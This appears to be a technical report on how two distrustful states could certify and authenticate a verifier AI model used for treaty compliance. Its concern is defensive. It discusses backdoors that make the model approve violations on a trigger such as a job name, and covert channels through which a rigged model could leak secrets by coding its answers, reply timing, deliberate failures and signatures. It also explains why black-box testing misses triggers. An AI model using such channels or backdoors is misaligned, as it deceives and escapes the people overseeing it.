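# What access host and inspector need to a verifier model before it is used

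## The verifier model, its two users and what each must check

A verifier model is an AI model that reads one party's secret records and reports to another party only whether they show compliance with an agreement. The obvious users are two states that distrust each other. The host owns the records and wants nobody else to see them, while the inspector has to judge whether the host is complying. A model reads the records because neither side's staff would be an acceptable go-between.

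The model could fail either user. It might pass some of the host's secrets to the inspector along with the verdict, which is called leakage. It might also return "compliant" for records that show a violation, either always or only under conditions someone chose in advance, which is called rubber-stamping. Both governments will therefore want to examine the model before they use it. What they can find out depends on whether they may only put questions to the model or may also retrain a copy, look at its internal numbers, or read the code and data that produced it.

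Cryptographers can already prove facts about secret data, but their methods suit exact statements. Rowstron (2026) notes in *Agentic Witnessing* that a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone of a fact without revealing the data behind it, can handle an algebraic constraint but not a question like whether a program does what its description claims. A language model could instead run on encrypted records, but Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put the reported time for this at hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). For now, the model has to read the records unencrypted, and both the host and the inspector have to trust it.

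### What exists so far

No known treaty relies on a verifier model. There are a few proposals and some recent prototypes.

The proposal closest to treaty use is in an appendix to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a survey of ways in which states could check each other's AI projects. Country X, the inspector, develops a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories. Country Y, the host, must run it over all the inputs and outputs of its own AI systems. Y checks that the classifier can send back only a tiny amount of information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". Anything classed as "not permitted" gets a closer inspection, perhaps by a multinational committee whose computers have no network connection. Scher and Thiergart have no experimental evidence for the scheme, but they think the classifier could miss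 a lot and still be useful, because a serious violation would take many queries and discovering even one would have large consequences. They rate the idea as of medium feasibility and one to two years away, and they guess that it would add less than 10% to the cost of running the monitored models.

The same survey outlines an "evaluations bot" that two countries would design together and then run on each other's models. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to four years for the wider class of AI systems that work on secret data and output only a harmless result, but they caution that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy.

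*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov et al., 2025) makes the general case that a capable model can act as a trusted third party. The model should keep no memory between sessions and run under strict limits on what information enters and leaves it. The proposal also assumes that the model is trustworthy, and between hostile states it depends mostly on that assumption.

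The prototypes make a similar assumption. Duddu and He run language models inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields its contents from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement about which code it is running. They report that a model can still reveal sensitive inputs in its answers, so they add further training and an output monitor to reduce these leaks. They consider adversaries who send hostile queries, but not adversaries who tamper with the model before it is installed. Rowstron tested a sealed auditing model on the published software of 21 computer science papers, and his design assumes that both sides trust the auditor. These experiments do not address how two governments would come to trust it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that many technologies across the field have yet to be built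 or stress-tested.

In several of these papers, "the Verifier" means the inspecting party and "the Prover" means the host. The software that does the reading has other names, such as "Auditor" in Rowstron's paper.

### Illustration: forty questions about training logs

Suppose two states agree to cap the computing power used in any single AI training run. The host's data centre keeps training logs, which record what each job ran, on how many chips and for how long. The inspector could use these logs to check whether a run exceeded the cap, but is not allowed to read them because they would also reveal a good deal about how the host builds its models.

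One of the two sides takes an open-weight language model with 70 billion weights and trains it further to read logs. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's behaviour, and anybody can download those of an open-weight model. The adapted model runs in a sealed room at the host's data centre. On each visit the inspector may ask at most 40 questions, such as "Is every run in these logs below the ceiling?", and receives one of four answers to each: true, false, unsure or error. A small separate program, the output gate, blocks any other output.

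The list of answers and the limit of 40 follow Rowstron's prototype. The treaty, the model and the room are imaginary.

A model could leak a secret even through such limited answers, by using "unsure" and "error" in a prearranged code that reveals the secret piece by piece. A model that rubber-stamps might answer "true" whenever a job in the logs has a name of a certain form, however large the run. A backdoor is behaviour of this kind, planted in a model so that it appears only when a chosen signal is present. The signal, here the job name, is called the trigger.

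### Certification and authentication

Nuclear arms control has had this problem for decades, with radiation detectors instead of language models. An inspector could measure an object's gamma-ray spectrum to confirm that it is a warhead, but the full spectrum reveals information about the warhead's design. The standard solution is an information barrier. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007), a set of slides from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, defines this as technology and procedures that keep the host's classified information from the inspector while still allowing an accurate assessment of what the host has declared. The detector takes the intrusive measurement, and the inspector learns only whether the object met the agreed criteria. US laboratories demonstrated such a system at Los Alamos in August 2000, according to *Authentication Procedures*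 (Kouzes, Pura and colleagues, 2001), a report by a working group of US government experts.

A barrier still requires trust. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes the challenge as moving from the warhead to the barrier itself. Someone must now show that the barrier neither leaks secrets nor falsifies the result. Using a verifier model to read the logs likewise moves the problem from the logs to the model.

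What the engineers call certification is how the host becomes confident that the equipment is safe to have in its facility and will not reveal sensitive information beyond what the treaty allows. Authentication is how the inspector becomes confident that the equipment's reports are true. These definitions roughly follow *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019), the most useful Sandia paper for this report. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Kouzes and colleagues mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses "authentication" for checks on the data and "vulnerability assessment" for checks on the equipment.

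For certification, Tolk lists procedures beyond those that both sides need. The host tests for radio, cable and acoustic emissions and looks for side channels, which are accidental signals in the way the equipment works. His example is a short counting time, which would let the inspector infer that the radioactive source is strong. The time a verifier model takes to answer a question could similarly reveal the length of the logs, since longer logs take longer to read.

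Tolk recommends performance testing for authentication but warns that it will not detect "hidden switches", features that make a device behave correctly during the test and give altered results in real use. A backdoor is a hidden switch in a trained model. Tolk's warning is based on engineering reasoning about detectors, not experiments, but it also applies to models because an adversary who chooses the trigger can choose one that the testers are unlikely to try.

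In a two-sided treaty, each state is both host and inspector, as Brotz points out. This moderates what each state demands, because a government that insists on examining the internals of the other side's verifier model will have to allow the same examination of its own.

Little of this comes from treaty experience. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), authentication under New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, was rather limited because the measurements themselves were limited. Arms control offers worked-out concepts and some field demonstrations.

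### Who had the model last

How much each side must check depends on who supplied the equipment. Under Brotz's rule, the supplier is the last party to have sole control of the equipment. If the host buys an ordinary commercial detector and has it ready when the inspectors arrive, the inspectors must treat it as supplied by the host, whoever made it.

The opposing party is the side that did not have last sole control of the model, so it has the most reason to check it. If the host adapted the 70-billion-parameter model, the inspector is the opposing party. The host knows what went into the adaptation, so leakage is a modest worry. The inspector, however, will want a lot of evidence before it believes a "true" from a model that its adversary trained to judge the adversary's own logs. If the inspector adapted the model, the host is the opposing party and has to give a foreign-trained model access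 to its secrets. The inspector then need not worry much about the model approving the host's claims without properly checking them.

Nuclear practice leans towards host supply. Kouzes and colleagues describe a "Host supply" scenario, meant to give the host's classified information the strongest protection. They note that the inspector must still establish that the system measures correctly and has no hidden features that pass false information. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, slides from a meeting in Beijing, likewise expects that the host will want to own any digital computer involved and to vet it heavily. If states carry this habit over to AI, the inspector will be the one that needs deep access.

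Scher and Thiergart instead have the inspector build the classifier. They also want to hide its workings and judgements from the host, so that the host cannot learn to get around them. This fits poorly with Brotz's rule, because the host has the most reason to look inside the model but is not allowed to. The host can check only that the output channel is narrow.

The third option is joint supply. Brotz allows for equipment that the two sides assemble from parts each has provided, and the evaluations bot would be a joint product from the design stage on. Scher and Thiergart suggest that this process would give both countries confidence that the bot has no backdoor. That seems optimistic, because one team can contribute training examples whose effect the other does not notice, even when they work in the same room. Both sides therefore still need access to the model, though joint development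 makes their needs more equal.

An inspector-supplied detector can also become a host-supplied one by accident. Certification may require intrusive access with no inspector present, which *Differential fuzz testing* calls "a prime opportunity for tampering" by the host. Under Brotz's rule, a detector left overnight in the host's laboratory counts as host-supplied the next morning. Each side will therefore want to be the last to examine the detector, and only one can be. This is easier to resolve with software, because the host can take away a perfect copy of a model and do what it likes to the copy while the original stays under seal. Detectors are expensive to duplicate, and no two are quite identical.

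The rule fits the base model badly, because a company made it rather than either state. That company may have its offices in one of the two states, and anything planted before the download predates either state's "last sole control". For commercial parts, Tolk recommends the blind buy, an anonymous purchase that prevents the seller from doctoring the item meant for a particular buyer. A public download gives much the same protection because everybody receives the same file, but it doesn't protect against a flaw the developer put in that file.

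### The agreed functions, and no others

According to Brotz, whoever checks the equipment must confirm that it does what the parties agreed it would do and that it does nothing else. The agreed function of a verifier model is to recognise violations in the logs. Leakage or a backdoor would fail the second requirement.

A large language model does poorly by that standard. Kouzes and colleagues want components with no extraneous functions, and they prefer an older processor to a newer one with many unnecessary features, because every extra feature raises the cost of authentication. A general-purpose model with 70 billion weights can write verse, translate Korean and do thousands of other things that a treaty doesn't require. The output gate partly solves this problem. It blocks outputs such as poems, which makes most of these abilities irrelevant, so the parties need only worry about functions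 that can change which of the four answers comes out. This helps the host more than the inspector, because the gate cannot distinguish a false "true" from a correct one.

Brotz distinguishes two kinds of comparison for checking equipment against the two aims. In an exact comparison, the inspector already has a version it trusts, often called a golden copy, and checks that the item matches it bit for bit. In a functional comparison, no trusted version exists yet, so the inspector works out what the item does and compares that with the list of agreed functions.

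Two parties can easily check whether they hold exactly the same model by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. At two bytes per weight, the model in the illustration is a file of about 140 gigabytes, while its hash might be 256 bits long. Changing even one bit of one weight changes the hash. If the two parties compute the hash independently and get the same result, they can be sure that they hold the same model, provided that the file they hashed is the one that runs.

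For functional comparison, the requirement might be that the model answers "true" if every run is below the ceiling and "false" if any run is not, and that nothing else in the logs affects the answer. Somebody would then have to show that the model's 70 billion parameters implement this rule, and only this rule, for any logs the host might present. No complete method for doing so exists. Even for conventional electronics, Brotz found that many of the tools for functional comparison were still research topics or missing.

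Conventional software can at least be checked in stages. Brotz would have inspectors compare the source code with the requirements, then the compiled program with the source code, after which the compiled program can serve as the golden copy for every later visit. A trained model has no equivalent source code. Reading the training program and training data does not tell inspectors what the resulting weights will do with a particular log, so they have no equivalent way to check the weights before adopting them as the golden copy. A hash can show that the model in the sealed room is the one that passed inspection, but not whether it should have passed.

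The remaining methods are all incomplete, so Brotz suggests measuring how well each one works. The method would be tested on several versions of a design, some faithful and some with functions secretly added or removed. Its sensitivity is the share of faithful versions that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of altered ones that it catches. He would have one organisation build the equipment and another run blind tests on it. For verifier models, this means planting backdoors in some copies and asking a team that doesn't know which copies were altered to find them. A good score would be evidence that the method finds backdoors like the planted ones, but a state with a large budget may plant a different kind.

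Host and inspector should not expect their checks to make them certain of the model. Kouzes and colleagues draw a conceptual curve, not based on data, in which confidence in a radiation detector rises with money and time but never reaches 100%, and each further gain takes more of both. Confidence in a neural network seems unlikely to do better.

### Four levels of access

The usual terms for access come from the auditing of AI companies. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that outside auditors were getting too little access, and set out a scheme that later papers have mostly adapted. With black-box access, an auditor designs inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full access to the system: the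 weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while it runs) and the gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the result. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as source code, training data and documentation.

Sources classify fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further) differently. Casper and colleagues put it under white-box access. They add that a company can offer it through an interface, so that the training happens on the company's machines and the auditor never holds the weights. They call an interface broad enough to run any such procedure "de facto white-box" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also count fine-tuning as white-box, in a newer scheme that grades information about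 the model and time for the evaluation separately from access to the model. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access.

The meanings of the other labels also vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access and uses grey-box access to mean logs and prompts with no view of the model's internals. If a treaty promised only "white-box access", the parties could dispute whether that included the training data, so the treaty should list the permitted operations.

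It makes sense to treat fine-tuning as a separate level of access to a verifier model. A party can allow fine-tuning without revealing the weights, and it gives a different kind of evidence, about how the model's behaviour changes with further training.

| Access | What the checking party may do | Place in the scheme of Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and see outputs | Black-box |
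| Fine-tuning | Train a copy further and observe how it changes | White-box, or de facto white-box through an interface |
| White-box | Read the weights and watch the internal activity as the model runs | White-box |
| Source-and-data review | Examine training code, training data, prompts and surrounding software | Outside-the-box |

*Frontier AI Auditing* treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative, each including the one before, and outside-the-box access as separate. A state could hand over all its training code and withhold the weights, or the reverse.

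The reasons for withholding access also differ from those in the commercial case, where a company keeps auditors away from its weights because the weights are its product. Most of that concern disappears with an open-weight base model, since both governments can download it. But if the host adapted the model on real training logs, the adapted weights may hold traces of those logs, and an inspector who received the weights might recover some of the logs. The host would do better to adapt the model on invented logs.

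The remaining concern, and the reason Scher and Thiergart want to hide the classifier, is that a host with the weights can use gradients to search for small changes to its logs that turn a "false" into a "true". Casper and colleagues report that such attacks are generally stronger and more efficient than attacks by querying alone. So the access that helps the host with certification also helps it cheat. But secrecy may protect the inspector less than it seems to. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, came from people who had developed them on open models. In the illustration, the host has the base model in any case and can develop attacks on that.

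## How much the answers themselves can leak

If only a short series of answers from a fixed list can leave the sealed room, there is a limit to how much information the host can lose. The limit is the same whether the model is honest or a hostile intelligence service built it to steal secrets. The host can therefore address part of its security concern without seeing or understanding the model's 70 billion weights, but it has to check the output gate, the number of questions and the room.

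The same idea is used in ordinary software security. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) puts a fixed filter between a language model and the programs it can call, then bounds how much a manipulated model can leak per message by counting the messages the filter would allow. For a verifier model, the most useful design is Rowstron's prototype, Agentic Witnessing.

### How Agentic Witnessing works

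The inspector uses its own language model to plan the questions. The verifier model runs in sealed hardware, and the host runs a file server.

1. The host issues a signed ticket with a one-time random number, the time, the maximum number of questions (40 in Rowstron's example) and the maximum number of file requests the verifier model may make per question (50).
2. The host starts the verifier model's software inside a trusted execution environment, and both sides compare the hardware's signed statement with the published code.
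3. The host hashes every file in its records and hands over the list of hashes. After this it cannot swap a file, because the session stops if a file doesn't match its hash.
4. The inspector sends a question. The verifier model investigates with three commands: list the files, read a file, search the records. The host's server carries out these commands and has no other contact with the model.
5. The model settles on an answer. A hard-coded filter lets it through only if it is "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and the inspector gets no explanation.
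6. Throughout, both ends keep a running hash of every request and every file, and sign it. The host also countersigns each answer.
7. At the end the software writes a full log, including the model's reasoning, and encrypts it with the host's key. Both sides get a copy, but the inspector cannot open its copy unless the host agrees.

The signed transcript is mainly meant to deter the host from planting instructions to the model in the host's own files, which Rowstron concedes he cannot prevent, because an attempt would leave signed proof. That may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but a state that had cheated on a treaty would presumably refuse to unlock the log.

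### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron treated the published code of his 21 papers as if it were secret. For each paper, the inspector's model had to determine five things: whether the code implements the paper, whether there is good evidence that the paper's results came from it, whether it seems complete and tested, whether it is production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography is correct. The model broke these down into short true-or-false questions. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 questions.

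When given the right paper, the system found that 18 of the 21 codebases implemented it, two did so partially and one did not. For 19 of the codebases, it found good evidence that the results came from the code. Rowstron looked into the five unexpected answers and thinks they are correct.

Rowstron then ran negative controls, pairing each codebase with a paper chosen at random from the other 20. All 42 answers to the first two questions were "no", as they should have been. The test was fairly easy, since the code for one system rarely looks like the description of another, and a state hiding a violation would take more care. An early draft of his own paper accidentally provided better evidence of the system's sensitivity. The draft described limits on questions and file requests that he had not yet programmed, and when he ran the system on his own code, it reported them missing.

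The answers to the other three questions were less consistent. The code was identical in both runs, so the wrong paper should not have affected them, yet 18 of the 63 changed. Eight of the changes concerned the cryptography. Rowstron attributes them to borderline cases. As a further check, he gave Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, full access to the code and papers. It agreed with every answer to the first two questions and disagreed with 11 of the other 63. The agreement is weaker evidence because the verifier model was also a Gemini model.

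The prototype also falls short of what a treaty would need. Rowstron emulated the sealed hardware on an ordinary processor, and his software sent file contents to a remote Gemini model because the largest models do the job better than those small enough to run inside the sealed hardware. No government would accept this for secret records. The budget also looks tight, since seven of the 21 codebases needed more than 40 questions over the whole audit.

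### Deriving the bound

Suppose the inspector asks K questions and each has A possible answers. It goes home with one of A^K possible sequences of answers. Whatever the model does, the host's secrets can affect only which of these sequences comes out, so the inspector can tell apart at most A^K cases. In bits:

leakage ≤ log₂(A^K) = K × log₂(A)

With four possible answers per question, log₂(A) is 2, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. This limit holds even if the inspector chooses each question based on earlier answers, because the number of possible answer sequences stays the same.

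*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves more generally that no program can leak more than the logarithm of its number of possible outputs. A program reaches that limit only if the secret fully determines the output and all outputs are equally likely. Someone rigging a model would aim for this limit by designing a code that uses the four answers equally often. An honest model's answers give the inspector far less information. If the inspector is already 95% sure that the answer will be "true" and otherwise expects "false", each honest answer gives about 0.29 bits on average, or 11 bits over the session.

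The usual measure of leakage is mutual information. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that it describes the average over many uses of a channel, so it is the wrong measure for an adversary who sees only a few outputs. A model that reveals an 80-bit launch code one time in ten, and otherwise nothing, leaks only about 8 bits on average, even though each leak exposes the whole code. The counting bound doesn't have this weakness. Each sequence of answers can prompt one best guess, so 80 bits of answers can multiply the inspector's chance of guessing a secret by at most 2^80. For a random 256-bit encryption key, that chance is still at most 1 in 2^176.

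The bound also doesn't depend on guessing the adversary's methods. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the same counting to an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out through its ordinary replies. It favors this approach on the grounds that capable attackers may be more creative than any fixed set of assumptions allows for.

This depends on the gate, which has to sit outside the model's control. In Rowstron's prototype, the filter runs in the same sealed container as the rest of the auditing software. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial sealed hardware. He would give the security-critical checks to very small devices instead. His precedent is TrustGuard, an output checker that re-executes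 parts of another processor's work and takes only 3,543 lines of hardware description code. A gate that compares a reply with four words should need far fewer lines, and experts from both sides could read all of them.

### Repeated visits

Rowstron argues that the budget is too small to leak a 256-bit key or model weights. For the key, this is true of a single session, but four sessions carry 320 bits, enough to leak all of it.

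Rowstron's verifier model keeps no memory between sessions, but a key could still leak over several sessions because the inspector can keep track of which parts have been sent. A slight change in the wording of a question could prompt a rigged model to send the next part. If the model has not been rigged, the inspector has to ask about the key directly, for example whether its first bit is 1. The host can block such questions by approving every question in advance, which Rowstron suggests as an extension, but approval would not stop a rigged model from answering innocent questions in code. The host's best protection is to keep keys out of the records.

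Large files are safe because, at 80 bits a session, leaking a 140-gigabyte weight file (1.12 trillion bits) would take 14 billion sessions, or 38 million years at one a day. But much of what governments most want to hide is short. Identifying any square metre on Earth takes 49 bits, so a single session could give away the location of a secret site. Monthly visits for ten years would allow 9,600 bits, enough for the coordinates of almost 200 sites. The treaty should therefore limit how many bits the answers can leak over its whole lifetime, as well as in each visit.

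A model that gives a verdict on every item, as Scher and Thiergart's classifier might, could leak much more. Cankaya's figure for a fleet of 200,000 AI chips is about 17 billion requests a day. If the inspector saw "permitted" or "not permitted" for each one, a rigged classifier could send out 2.1 gigabytes a day and leak the whole 140-gigabyte file in 66 days. The inspector should instead get only a daily total of the violations, which would carry at most 34 bits.

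### What the bound leaves out

The 80 bits cover only the answers. The inspector can also see when a reply arrives, whether one arrives at all, and what comes attached to it. The table shows how much a rigged system could send through these routes in 40 questions if nobody closed them.

| What the inspector can observe | Bits in 40 questions | Sessions needed for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| The four answers | 80 | 4 |
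| The answers, and whether a reply arrives | 93 | 3 |
| The answers, and a delay of up to 20 minutes read to the nearest minute | 253 | 2 |
| The answers, and the same delay read to the nearest second | 489 | 1 |
| The answers, each with a signature from a rigged signing program | about 10,000 | 1 |

To keep a model from leaking information through its response time, Rowstron suggests giving every reply the same delay, for example 20 minutes, but he did not implement this. His prototype relies on irregular network delays to obscure the timing. These might hide a difference of a second, but a rigged model can delay its reply by several minutes.

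With a fixed delay of 20 minutes per question, 40 questions take 13 hours and 20 minutes, while the longest of his 21 audits took 85 minutes. Questions in those audits took about 50 to 135 seconds on average, so a five-minute delay might be enough, which would shorten the session to 3 hours and 20 minutes. Any answer that wasn't ready in time would have to count as "error". Alternatively, the gate could hold all the answers and release them together at an agreed hour. This avoids the wait between questions, but the inspector can no longer base its next question on the last answer.

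The delay has to come from equipment that the model doesn't control. In Cankaya's design, the host receives each outgoing message and resends it at batched or random times. Resending also removes anything hidden in the light signal itself. A fibre splitter returns a copy of the forwarded message to the inspector's device, so the inspector can check that the host didn't change it.

Cankaya also warns that a device can leak one bit by failing on purpose. His design has computers from each side process the same records and releases a result only if their outputs match. A single machine can therefore block the result by giving a wrong output, and the absence of a result conveys the bit. He wants the two sides to agree on a limit for such faults and to investigate if the faults exceed it.

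In Agentic Witnessing, "error" is one of the four answers, so the 80 bits already include it. A crash amounts to a fifth answer, which raises the total to 93 bits. Uncounted retries would be worse, because a rigged model could fail repeatedly and send information each time. Every reply should therefore count against the budget, including failures, and restarting a session should not restore the 40 questions. This is hard on an honest inspector with unreliable equipment, but accidental failures are hard to tell from deliberate ones. Cankaya mentions that a cosmic ray can flip a bit, for example. He leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries the parties should accept.

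Cold War arms control ran into the problem of answers leaking extra information in the 1970s. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the United States planned to shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos so that the Soviet Union could count them but not locate them. A sealed unit in each silo would answer "missile" or "no missile" and attach a checksum from a cryptographic module of Soviet design. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia realised that the module could hide information about the silo in the checksum, where ten bits would be enough to identify one silo in 1,000. The details are uncertain because Simmons wrote the story down two decades later, and one reader doubts that the treaty in question limited those missiles.

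Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed that in some signature schemes a third of the transmitted bits carry the message, a third prove that it is genuine, and the last third can carry a hidden message. The signature still checks as valid. Only a receiver who shares the signer's secret key can read the hidden message, and detecting that message is as hard as breaking the scheme.

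Agentic Witnessing sends the inspector a signature with every answer. A signature of the type Rowstron uses can hide roughly 250 bits, so 40 signatures could carry about 10,000. The verifier model cannot exploit this by itself, because a separate program does the signing, but the host would have to check that program as carefully as the gate. The encrypted log could leak even more. Its length alone shows roughly how much the model read, and an inspector could keep its copy until someone steals the key. Cankaya's rule is that confidential data should not leave the facility, even encrypted. For a treaty, a panel with four lamps that both sides can see might be better than a signed message.

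**Physical emissions.** The machine might also send data by radio or through its power cable, which Cankaya expects to be the fastest of the physical routes. For an entire data centre, he thinks keeping hidden signals below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. That limit would be far too loose for the sealed room, where even one bit per second would leak 48,000 bits over a session of 13 hours and 20 minutes, 600 times what the answers can carry. The fixed 20-minute delay makes this worse by keeping the secrets in the machine for longer. Cankaya accepts that the room needs stricter protection, since even a single-digit number of bits could matter there. It may hold only three racks of servers, which would make it easier to guard than a data centre.

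Rowstron's software discards everything when the session ends. Otherwise, an inspector who took the machine, or only its disk, would have the records themselves. Even if the machine stayed in the room, it could store secrets from earlier visits, including some that the host had since deleted, and use the budgets of later visits to send them. Cankaya proposes wiping the memory by filling it completely with random data, which leaves no room for anything else, and then spot-checking that all the random data is there. He estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of AI servers and hours for their disks. Experiments with this method are at an early stage.

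### Why the gate does not stop rubber-stamping

All of this protects the host, but it doesn't protect the inspector from a false verdict. The gate passes a false "true" as readily as a correct one, and a host that has broken the treaty needs only one false "true" to hide the violation. The treaty can limit how many bits leak, but a false verdict takes only one bit, so the limit can't prevent it.

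Tightening the gate can hurt the inspector. Cutting the list of answers to "true" and "false" halves the ceiling to 40 bits, but the model must then force doubtful cases into one or the other. Asking fewer questions gives the inspector fewer chances to notice inconsistencies. For example, the system judged StreamBox, one of Rowstron's codebases, complete and tested, but Gemini CLI later found that its source files were empty. Nobody had tampered with anything. The system had also answered that the code did not implement its paper, so an inspector who asked both questions would have seen that something was wrong, while one limited to the question about completeness would have been satisfied.

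Overlapping questions help catch honest mistakes like this one, but a model rigged to approve a violation can give the same false answer to every version of the question. The inspector sees only one of four possible words each time, with no reasons, so nothing in the session will contradict the false answer.

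## Querying the model without seeing inside it

Before the model is used, the inspector can check it for false verdicts by giving it records that the inspector wrote and knows the right answers to. The host can run a similar test with invented secrets. Both tests need only black-box access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors of commercial AI systems should always get at least query access. Queries test the finished model directly. An auditor who has only the training data or training code cannot be sure how the finished model behaves, because the same data or code can produce many different models. Querying also discloses little, works before the model goes into service and costs less than the alternatives. Auditors can reuse their tests on a model of a different design, so two governments could negotiate a test procedure once and repeat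 it for each new version.

Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum and admit that, among other things, it can't reveal what the developers intended. In an audit of a hiring tool, intent may matter only if the case goes to court, but it is a large part of what the opposing party wants to know about a verifier model.

### How the inspector tests for missed violations

In the illustration, the inspector wants to know whether the model notices a training run above the ceiling. It could proceed as follows.

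1. The inspector writes pairs of logs. One log in each pair is compliant, and the other is identical except for a violation, such as a run above the ceiling or a large run recorded as several small jobs.
2. It writes down the correct answers, hashes the logs and answers together, and gives the host the hash. After this it cannot change the answer key without the host noticing.
3. It loads the logs in random order, through the same software that will load the real ones, and restarts the model after each.
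4. It asks the questions it would ask on a real visit.
5. It counts the violations the model missed, the compliant logs it wrongly called violations, and the "unsure" and "error" answers.
6. It repeats some of the tests with different job names, dates and order of entries, none of which should change the answer.

The test includes compliant logs because a model that answered "false" to everything would never miss a violation. The parties also have to agree in advance how to count "unsure" answers. If an "unsure" answer leads to a closer inspection, as "not permitted" does in Scher and Thiergart's scheme, it is more like a catch than a miss.

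If the host adapted the model, it should not see the tests beforehand. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can change a model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. They add that black-box access usually prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. The two states can partly avoid this problem by running the tests both with and without the output gate. Invented logs contain no secrets, so the inspector can safely read everything the model writes about them. If the model writes that a run exceeds the ceiling and then answers "true", the inspector has found a fault that the gate would have hidden.

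### How the host tests for leakage

The host writes a dummy log and makes copies that differ only in an invented secret with no bearing on compliance, such as an encryption key or the coordinates of a site. The host asks the same questions about each copy and compares the answers, the time each one took and any failures. If the answers change with the secret, information about it is leaking. This procedure is based on reasoning about what a leak would look like, not on trials with verifier models.

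Answers can also vary for innocent reasons, since language models usually choose their words with some randomness. The host should turn this randomness off where possible, or else run each copy several times to measure how much its answers vary. Answers to borderline questions vary the most. In Rowstron's test, 18 of 63 answers changed when they should not have, and variation of that size could hide a leak, so the host has a reason to insist on questions with clear answers.

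A model rigged to leak also needs a trigger. The inspector doesn't write the host's logs, so the most likely trigger is the wording of a question. If the treaty fixes, say, 40 questions word for word and the model restarts after each one, the host can check for a trigger by trying all 40.

The host could also run the model privately on its real logs before a visit to see the answers the inspector would get. This would test for leakage better than any dummy log could. The inspector should still refuse, because the host could keep editing its logs until the model answered "true" despite a violation. Casper and colleagues list several kinds of attack that need only queries. Capping the host's private queries would limit such attacks.

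### What a clean result proves

Suppose the model misses a fraction p of the violations of a certain kind. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible, the inspector sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a miss, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 10,000 tests the bound is 0.03%, or one missed violation in 3,300. A single miss among the 10,000 would raise it to 0.047%. At the speed of Rowstron's prototype, one machine would need six to sixteen days to answer 10,000 questions. The host can apply the same formula to pairs of dummy logs, counting a pair as a failure if the answers differ.

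This works only if the tests are independent. Ten thousand copies of one log with different job names are closer to one test than to 10,000.

In practice the model will miss some violations. Suppose its supplier says it misses 5% through honest error, which the inspector might accept, and the inspector wants to check that the true rate isn't higher. The table gives the approximate number of tests needed if the inspector accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a model that really misses 5% and a 5% chance of passing the worse one.

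| True miss rate | Tests needed to distinguish it from 5% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 290 |
| 7% | 1,500 |
| 6% | 5,600 |
| 5.5% | 21,500 |

These figures come from the standard formula for comparing an unknown rate p₁ with a claimed rate p₀:

n ≈ [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Halving the gap between two miss rates roughly quadruples the number of tests needed to tell them apart. A few hundred tests will expose a bad model, but slight tampering can be hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary mistakes. If someone rigged the model to approve one extra violation in every 200, its miss rate would rise from about 5% to about 5.5%, and 10,000 tests would fail to detect the increase about three times in ten.

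The treaty also has to specify who must prove what. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose the model is tested on 10,000 violations. If the inspector has to prove that the miss rate is above 5%, it needs at least 536 misses. If the supplier has to prove that the rate is below 5%, there can be at most 464. With 500 misses, neither side could prove its case, so whether the model goes into use would depend on the presumption. The opposing party will probably want the supplier to carry the burden of proof.

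### Why testing does not reach triggers

These figures apply only to the kind of logs that the inspector tested, and the host supplies the real logs. Random misses are of little use to a host that wants to hide a particular violation, but a backdoor lets it choose which violation the model misses.

A language model's vocabulary often has about 100,000 tokens, so a trigger ten tokens long, which might be a longish job name, could be any of 100,000^10, or 10^50, sequences. Running the model on a log of 100,000 tokens tests nearly 100,000 overlapping ten-token sequences at once. Running it on 10,000 such logs would test about 10^9 sequences, or one in every 10^41 possible triggers.

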